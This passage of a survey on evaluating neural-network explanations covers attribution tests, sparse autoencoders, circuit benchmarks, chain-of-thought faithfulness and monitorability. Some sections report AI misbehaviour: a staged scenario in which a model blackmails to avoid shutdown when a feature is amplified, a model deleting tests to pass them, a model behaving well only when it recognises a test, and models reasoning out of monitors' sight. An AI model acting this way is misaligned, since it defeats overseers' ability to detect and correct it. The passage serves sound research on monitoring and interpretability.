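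Song and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which the correct answer always equals the first of two inputs. A map that varies with the network will sometimes mark the second input as important, and removing that input leaves the first, which still gives the answer. If a map marks the first input regardless of the network, removing the marked input always removes the answer, so that map scores better. A good ROAR score therefore doesn't prove that a map describes the network. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the squared and variance methods tended to remove whole objects, so these methods may score well partly because they remove compact regions. Song and colleagues still consider ROAR useful if researchers report how blurry the maps are.

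Another way to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs is to include them in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of changes to the input and the network's training included changes of that kind. For example, if a test will hide words, the developers should also hide words during training. The test can then be run on the same network that people use. This does not help a hospital that has bought an already trained network.

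### Infidelity and sensitivity

Deletion curves depend only on the order of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also uses their size. It treats the attribution as a forecast of how the output will change when someone subtracts an amount I from the input:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I · φ is the forecast, f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change, and E denotes the average over whichever changes the tester has chosen. Lower is better. In the max(a, b) example, the choice of changes decides which attribution wins:

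| What the tester deletes | Infidelity of 0 and 0 | Infidelity of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One input at a time | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both inputs together | 1 | 0 |

If the tester deletes a alone, b alone and both together equally often, the lowest infidelity comes from scoring each input one third, which neither attribution does. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that single-deletion scores are optimal when the tester removes one input at a time, and that Shapley values are optimal when the tester removes groups of inputs with particular frequencies.

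Completeness, which requires a method's scores to add up to the total change in output, is a poor test for a similar reason. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method designed to be complete passes automatically.

Yeh and colleagues also defined max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by at most a small distance r:

max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖

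Low sensitivity is desirable because two nearly identical X-rays should not normally get very different maps. But a method that produced the same map for every image would score a perfect zero, so sensitivity is useful only alongside a measure of fit. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate averaging of the maps of neighbouring inputs usually lowered both sensitivity and infidelity.

### Randomising the network

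An explanation of a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps for this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

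Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarse map. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. When the researchers kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to about zero almost at once. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies the gradients by the input, so people who judge such a map by eye may mistake the image's own structure for information about the network.

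*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the task. If an image contains a single object, a map may highlight that object even if the network has learned nothing. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation also passed the test on these images. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network.

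The reply weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but the reasoning behind the test still holds. A map that stays the same when the network changes cannot help anyone find a fault in that network. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

### Stability across retrained networks

In *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020), Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues compared the maps of different networks trained for the same task. They divided the data into five parts and trained five networks, each with a different part left out, to similar accuracy (within about three percentage points). They then measured how differently two networks' maps ranked the pixels of an image that one of the two had not seen in training.

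One of their measures, MeGe, is high when two networks that both classify an image correctly have similar maps for it. The other, ReCo, is high when maps differ more when only one network is right than when both are. It is 1 if a single threshold separates the two kinds of case perfectly and 0 if no threshold separates them at all. On ImageNet, ReCo was 0.20 for plain gradients and 0.59 for Petsiuk and colleagues' method.

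ReCo depends on the network as well as the explanation method. Fel and colleagues also trained networks under a constraint that stops the output from changing faster than the input. On a set of small photographs, this raised the ReCo of plain gradients from 0.15 to 0.81 at similar accuracy, but lowered that of one variant of Grad-CAM from 0.49 to 0.24.

Both measures fell when the researchers damaged the networks with random weights or wrong labels. A standard faithfulness score barely changed, as it should, because a map can accurately describe a bad network. Stability can conflict with faithfulness. For example, if one X-ray network relies on the left edge of a patch and an equally accurate one relies on the right edge, faithful maps of the two should differ, even though this makes the maps less stable.

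*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) formalizes this conflict by proving that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are strongly correlated. A computer has checked a version of the proof. A complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. The argument needs only two good models, one that relies more on the first of two inputs and one that relies more on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the pair unranked.

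### Networks with planted answers

If researchers know in advance what a model uses, they can check whether an attribution identifies it. The artificial data of Hooker and colleagues and the images with two objects both allow this check. Camburu shows that more than one explanation may be correct even when the model's rules are fully known.

In one of Camburu's examples, a program rates film reviews. It gives 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" gets 0.7. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". "Good" gets some of the credit because the rating would still be 0.6 without "nice", though a tester might expect "nice" to get all of it because the program used only that word.

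Another kind of explanation is a minimal sufficient subset, the smallest set of inputs that would by itself produce the same output. Here it contains only "nice". A benchmark that treated this set as the only correct answer would mark the Shapley values wrong, although the program's rules support both. Planted answers therefore work best when the designers avoid redundant inputs or state which kind of answer they expect.

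### Disagreement between tests

By late 2026 researchers were still debating how to choose among these tests. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, expressed eight of them in a common mathematical form and proved that some can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their examples include infidelity and two tests common for text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after deleting the selected words, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting all the other words, and should be small.

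In the max(a, b) example, suppose an explanation selects only a. Deleting a does not change the output, so the explanation's comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible result for this network. Keeping only a does not change the output either, so its sufficiency is 0, which is ideal. The explanation is therefore correct if interpreted as a claim that a was enough to produce the output, but not as a claim that a was necessary.

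Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't specify what it should claim. They conclude that its intended use should determine this. Their main example is the letter that American lenders must send to people they refuse, stating the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by their Shapley values, computed relative to an approved applicant. The law requires the stated reasons to be accurate, but the letters are also meant to help people improve their next application. As the earlier loan example showed, attributions such as Shapley values may be better for giving accurate reasons than for helping applicants improve.

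This convincingly explains many disagreements, but some come from flaws in the tests. ROAR gives blurry maps better scores, and this bias does not correspond to any claim about the network. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a similar flaw in tests for language models. Attribution methods spread their scores differently, so a test that removes words according to those scores may remove more information for one method than for another. The paper corrects the results for the expected loss of information.

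### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that two conclusions people usually draw from attributions don't follow for integrated gradients and SHAP. A positive score doesn't imply that increasing an input would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input doesn't matter.

Two networks with one input each show why. For both, the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. One network computes f(x) = x. The other's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs rise by 1 from baseline to input, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But if x increases to 1.1, the first output rises to 1.1, while the second, if it keeps falling at the same rate, drops to 0.8.

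The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs under the following assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the network simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The input can vary continuously within some range around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range. A black image usually meets this condition.
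- The network could be any member of a rich family. The family must include networks that behave in the way under investigation near the actual input and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the lowest chance of a correct decision among networks of the first kind, and sensitivity is the lowest chance among networks of the second. The theorem states that

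specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof constructs a network for any combination of score and local behaviour.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and real training might never produce the networks in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the network's output changed, then tried to infer that change from the attributions. With SHAP and integrated gradients, their accuracy was close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image tests treated single pixels as inputs, whereas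 a radiologist looks at whole regions, so these results are weaker evidence about how well people can use heat maps.

The theorem rules out using Shapley values, without further knowledge, to predict what a change to the input would do, but it does not make them wrong as a division of credit. It also does not cover plain gradients, which correctly describe the effects of sufficiently small changes, and it does not apply if the user knows that the network is linear.

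A recent experiment on a language model shows a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP attributions for 116 of the model's internal features with the effects of altering those features directly. The size of the SHAP scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects, at about 0.26 in a linear set-up. The correlation for the direction of the effects was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The plain weights of the linear predictor correlated much better with direction, at 0.41.

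Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question about the network and answering it by running the network on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided its output cannot change faster than its input. If the user must search every combination of pixels, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A hospital that already suspects that the network responds to the word "portable" needs far fewer runs, because it can erase the word from a few hundred X-rays and compare the scores before and after. Many X-rays don't contain the word, so the altered images would still resemble those in the training data.

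## Can a network's internal mechanisms and written reasoning be trusted as explanations?

Erasing the word "portable" from an X-ray can show that the word raised the pneumonia score, but it doesn't show the steps the network took to get from the word to the score. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for those steps in the numbers inside the network. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. A diagram of internal parts or a paragraph of reasoning is easier to follow than a heat map of pixels, but either may misdescribe the computation.

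### Features and sparse autoencoders

For any input, each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A neuron doesn't always stand for one thing. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recalls a famous example from an image classifier, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation became superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so a single neuron is hard to interpret on its own.

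A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the activations h of one layer, rewrites them as a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original from that list:

z = TopK(Wh + b)

ĥ = Vz + c

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) mostly used k = 32 and a list 64 times as long as h. A layer of 1,000 neurons would then get 64,000 entries, with at most 32 active at once. Researchers usually call these entries features and hope that each one matches a single concept the network uses.

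### Labels that also fit random networks

Nobody can inspect 64,000 features by hand, so researchers have a language model read the passages on which a feature is most active and write a label for it, such as "words about weather". To score the label, a program marks words in a set of passages, some where the feature was active and some where it was not, and a language model tries to tell them apart using only the label. The score is an AUC, the measure that Zech and colleagues used for their pneumonia networks. In an older test that takes more computation, the language model predicts the feature's activity word by word, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values.

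Heap and colleagues tested whether such scores distinguish a trained network from one that has learned nothing, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized parameters. The scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. As a control, they gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the labels then scored close to chance.

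Features of a random network can be given good labels because the network still responds to a given word fairly consistently. A feature may be active only on the word "however", and a label describing it that way would be true and easy to confirm. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew towards the later layers, as expected if later features are more abstract, while in the random models the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A label can therefore be accurate even if the feature reflects nothing the network learned, and a high average score can't rule this out.

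### Two features for "green"

Even in a trained network, a feature can be active without affecting the answer. *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes two features that were active when a model read the question "What is the color of grass?" Both had top passages and associated words related to green. Turning down one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while turning down the other had no effect.

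The second feature fed into parts of the model that write colours as numerical codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, turning down this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Both labels correctly mentioned green, but only the intervention showed which feature mattered for which question.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given question when turned down. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one, and the researchers scored its rankings from 0 (the right feature came first) to 1 (it came last), so random ordering would average 0.5. The average was 0.457 when Claude saw only the passages on which each feature was most active, the standard basis for naming features. It was 0.381 with information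 about which later features each one fed into, and 0.355 with the fullest description. Ten groups make a small test, but the standard method did hardly better than guessing.

Such mistakes could mislead anyone who monitors a model for bad behaviour. In a staged scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and finds material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to take part. Anthropic tested several features related to desperation, and only one of them made the model blackmail when turned up. The others seemed to concern talk about desperation, so an alarm based on them might go off when someone was merely discussing a desperate character in a novel.

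### How much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces

A circuit is a set of components and connections in a network that together carry out a task. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods for finding circuits in four language models. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, picking out a colour stated in a multiple-choice question, and answering school science questions.

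Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". To test whether a proposed circuit produces this answer, a program leaves the circuit alone and gives every other component the activations it would have had on a contrasting input, such as the same sentence with different names. If the circuit is responsible, the model should still predict "Mary". Because the replacement activations come from a real sentence, the method avoids giving components values they would never take, a problem similar to the grey holes in the ImageNet photographs.

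Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how far the model's score for one answer leads its score for the other, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. Suppose "Mary" leads by 5 in the whole network, trails by 5 when everything is replaced, and leads by 4 when only the circuit is intact. Then f is 9/10. It can exceed 1, because some components push against the right answer and a circuit may leave them out. A circuit like that outperforms the network, which makes it a poor description of the network.

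One of the benchmark's two scores therefore penalises any departure from 1. A program builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and computes the area between f and 1 across these sizes, so the best score is 0. The table compares random circuits with the method that scored best overall, which ranks connections using a version of integrated gradients.

| Task and model | Random circuits | Best overall method |
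|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Easier science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.22 |

These are large improvements on chance, but a score near zero doesn't mean the circuit is small enough to understand. If circuits with up to 2% of the connections reproduced nothing, and those with 5% or more reproduced everything, the score would still be about 0.03. In a large model, 5% of the connections can be too many for a person to follow.

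A circuit can also reproduce a model's behaviour without being the mechanism the model uses. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to complete the names task using a circuit they had chosen, then measured how well each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others. The best overall method had an AUC of 0.71, and the highest AUC for any method was 0.81. Testing the exact effect of each connection, one at a time, scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random ranking, even though the same procedure had been among the best on GPT-2. The researchers ran this slow procedure on fewer examples, which may explain part of the failure. They also note that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when several change together, as in the max(a, b) example, where deleting either input alone did nothing.

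Other teams soon improved on these results in a contest. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) attributes the gains in finding circuits to combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Does a model carry the one?

Researchers can know which components matter without knowing what they compute. The other half of the benchmark tests specific claims about the computation, such as the claim that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one.

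A researcher might propose that a model adds with the algorithm children learn, and that certain features hold the carried digit. Adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a 1, because 7 and 5 make 12, while adding 30 and 47 involves no carrying. To test the proposal, the researcher can record those features while the model adds 30 and 47, then insert the recorded values while it adds 17 and 25. If the proposal is right, the carried 1 should become 0, and the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

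The most successful method on Llama used the proposed algorithm to learn which directions in the activations to swap. It scored 54% on average across the layers and 65% at the best layer. On the Gemma 2 model, it scored 31% and 35%, and Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance. They can't tell whether the models add in some other way or hold the carried digit in a form that these methods miss.

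A claim about multiple-choice questions did much better. According to this claim, the model first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. When the researchers swapped the features that represent position in Llama, the model's answers matched the prediction in 77% of cases on average across layers and 91% at the best layer.

Sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons for these tests. The best layer scored 84% with neurons and 65% with sparse autoencoder features for the position of the right option in Gemma's colour questions, and 71% and 72% for the continent of a named city. This seriously weakens the case that such features are the network's natural units, although the tests cover only a few concepts that researchers had specified in advance. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for finding concepts nobody had thought of.

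For these tests of specific claims, Mueller and colleagues also left out every example the model answered wrongly. Their scores therefore cover only how models reach right answers, though a hospital would also want to know how they reach wrong ones.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can read a chain of thought without special tools because the model writes it in ordinary language. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) points out that they can't easily compare the stated reasons with the mechanisms inside the model, so they look for behaviour that contradicts the text.

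In the hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the cue probably caused the change. The researcher then checks the model's written reasoning for a statement that the cue influenced the answer. If 200 answers change and the reasoning includes such a statement in 50 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. Some answers would have changed anyway because answers vary between runs, so a careful researcher also repeats the questions without the cue.

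Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran such a test with questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. When the cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. DeepSeek-R1 still left it out in about two in five cases. A further experiment suggests that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, make the model's responses less faithful.

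A single acknowledgment rate can also hide large differences between kinds of cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. With an equal number of each, the average would be about 48%, far from both rates.

Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. This may mean that the text had little effect on the answer, or that the model corrected for an inserted error, in which case the text did matter. The paper also cites Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that existing faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with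 one another, not how the model works internally.

The objection limits what a good result can show. A model that changes its answer because of a cue but never mentions the cue has left a cause out of its written reasoning, regardless of its internal computation. Even when a model does mention the cue, the rest of its reasoning may be invented, so a 59% rate of mentioning the cue doesn't mean that 59% of the reasoning is faithful.

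Models also write unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint or edited their text. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* tested for this using standard questions. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Reasoning models generally did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

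### Monitorability

Monitorability is the degree to which a reader of a model's reasoning or other outputs can detect a particular property, such as cheating. For example, a safety team may want to catch a model that is supposed to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, but deletes the tests instead. The team may not need a full account of how the model reached its answer to detect this.

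A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful but easy to monitor. A model might write "the simplest way is to delete these tests" and then give a false account of how it found them, but a reader would still catch the cheating. Monitoring is harder when every step the model states is real but it leaves out the deletion. *Lie to Me* describes earlier research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left key factors out of their reasoning. The size of the problem varied sharply between model families.

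To test monitorability, a researcher collects some runs in which the model cheated and some in which it didn't, gives the written reasoning to a reader, and counts the catches and false alarms. If the reader flags 85 of 100 cheating runs and 10 of 100 honest ones, the estimated detection rate for this kind of cheating is 85% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. These rates may not hold for another reader or another kind of misbehaviour.

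Some newer models are harder to monitor in this way. Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey added that OpenAI had similarly found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, a monitor may have no reasoning to read, even if everything the model does write is true.

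### From activations to text

This loss of monitorability is one reason Lindsey gives for a change of direction in Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly tried to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that it now concentrates more on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Investigators also need to find out why models have misbehaved, for instance why they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the answer often depends on what was going on inside the model at the time.

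Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), they wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and reduced their reconstruction error, but could not say how the lower error was useful. It had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false.

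Partial understanding of a model can be enough to show that a safety result is misleading. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with recognising tests and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

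Several newer tools turn activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy reads an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They checked these findings with independent methods.

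Those checks are necessary because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. It does not penalize a false detail if the activation can still be rebuilt, and the writing copy is a language model fluent enough to make the detail sound plausible. An online critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that the writing copy can hallucinate the thoughts a monitor is supposed to detect, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation produced the description.

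A simpler tool reads out concepts from a model's middle layers as individual tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version in *Circuits Updates* in October. It includes a filter for spurious readouts, so this tool produces errors too. Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly becomes more urgent as written reasoning becomes a poorer guide. On the published evidence, tools that turn activations into text are better suited to investigations, where someone can check descriptions that are sometimes wrong, than to serving as the only safeguard, where nobody would catch the errors.

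### The case for complete accounts

Some researchers think the field is giving up too early. One reply to Nanda and colleagues argues that open-ended curiosity often drives important scientific discoveries, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that when practical results decide which projects survive, projects survive by beating a benchmark, whether or not anyone understands the network better. These arguments are about how to do research, and no experiment has settled them.

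Cammarata makes a more testable case that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs, and that researchers can study neurons directly without a sparse autoencoder. On this view, many of these neurons acquired their jobs in stages, each developing from the one before. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, treating the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A similar project in 2023 found about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

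The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions of neurons in a related Qwen model. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a closely related subject. A second test is more demanding because it intervenes on the network. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the network worse at predicting text, and then replaced its activity with values simulated from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

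That result addresses part of the objection from random networks, because a label can repair the model's predictions only if it captures something the model uses. Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the layers they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations, and short descriptions fit those activations, a full explanation may be more feasible than it looked in 2023.

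Describing each neuron falls far short of explaining how thousands of them produce an answer together. On the much smaller problem of two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of the algorithm they were looking for, even though they knew which one it was.

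## Do explanations help people foresee what a network will do?

To test whether explanations help people foresee a network's outputs, researchers ask people to predict those outputs and count how often they are right. Deletion curves, infidelity scores and circuit benchmarks don't measure this, because they compare an explanation with the network without involving people. A radiologist given a perfectly faithful heat map may still be unable to predict the network's output for the next patient.

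### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of interpretability by how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. Radiologists might diagnose patients with and without heat maps while researchers count the mistakes. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, such as asking members of the public to predict an output or pick the better of two explanations. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a rule list.

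Evaluations further from real use take fewer resources, but their relevance is less certain. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated. Researchers have often relied on proxies without that validation. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that research on language networks rarely included application-grounded evaluation, because such evaluation takes a long time and applies to only one use.

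### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Most experiments on prediction are human-grounded and take one of two forms. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the network's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the network's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a counterfactual task that asked people what would have to change to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict the output instead because this was easier to run on a large scale.

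The explanation must not reveal the output that people are asked to predict. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs around one input, displays the network's predicted probability, so anyone asked to predict the output for that same input could read it off. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. In their counterfactual test, which asked people about altered inputs, they explained only the original inputs.

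People can also predict a network's outputs quite well without any explanation. If the X-ray network is right about 90 of 100 patients, a radiologist who ignores the explanations and always predicts the correct diagnosis will match it 90 times. A score of 90% with explanations therefore doesn't show that they helped unless researchers also know the score without them. To prevent this shortcut, Hase and Bansal balanced the network's right and wrong outputs in their forward test, so that someone who always gave the true answer would score 50%.

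Participants were tested before and after seeing explanations, and their first scores served as the comparison without explanations. This cancels out differences between people, but practice alone could raise the second score. A separate group that took both tests without explanations would have measured the effect of practice.

### Early experiments with people

Hase and Bansal asked 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students completed 39 tests and made 2,166 predictions. Before seeing explanations, they predicted the network's output correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records.

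The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed after they saw each kind of explanation. The first two columns of numbers and the last two divide the same predictions in different ways.

| Explanation | Reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: weights for the most important words or facts | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor: a rule that usually guarantees the same output | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
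| Prototype: the most similar typical example | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary: step-by-step edits that flip the output | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| All four combined | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant, the ones for LIME on census records and for prototypes in counterfactual tests. The 95% margins of error were about 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate benefits. But with 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no explanation helped.

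In one failure, the network gave a positive rating to a review that called a film "bittersweet", and the Anchor explanation gave that word as the condition for the rating. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words, and the network rated it negative. The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so the students couldn't use it to predict the altered review's rating. Across all the explanations, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

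The students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the system's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 corresponded to a change in prediction accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran much larger experiments, with 3,800 participants in total. Their models were linear formulas for the prices of New York apartments, not deep networks. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups saw a model that used two or eight facts about each apartment and had a visible or hidden formula, with one group for each combination. The fifth group had no model. All four models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary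 apartments, so any difference between those groups came from how the model was presented.

People who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. Judging from the reported test statistic, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other groups, a large effect. People who saw the eight-fact formula did worst. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same pattern. A visible formula therefore helps people foresee a model's output if it is short enough to apply in their heads, but the formula for any deep network is too long for that.

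### Language models' own explanations

A language model can explain its answers in words, and an explanation can help a reader predict what the model will do even if it describes a bad policy. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that claims to refuse every prompt that contains the word "bomb" and no others. If the claim is true, a reader can foresee that the model will refuse a harmless question about a bath bomb and answer a dangerous one about poison.

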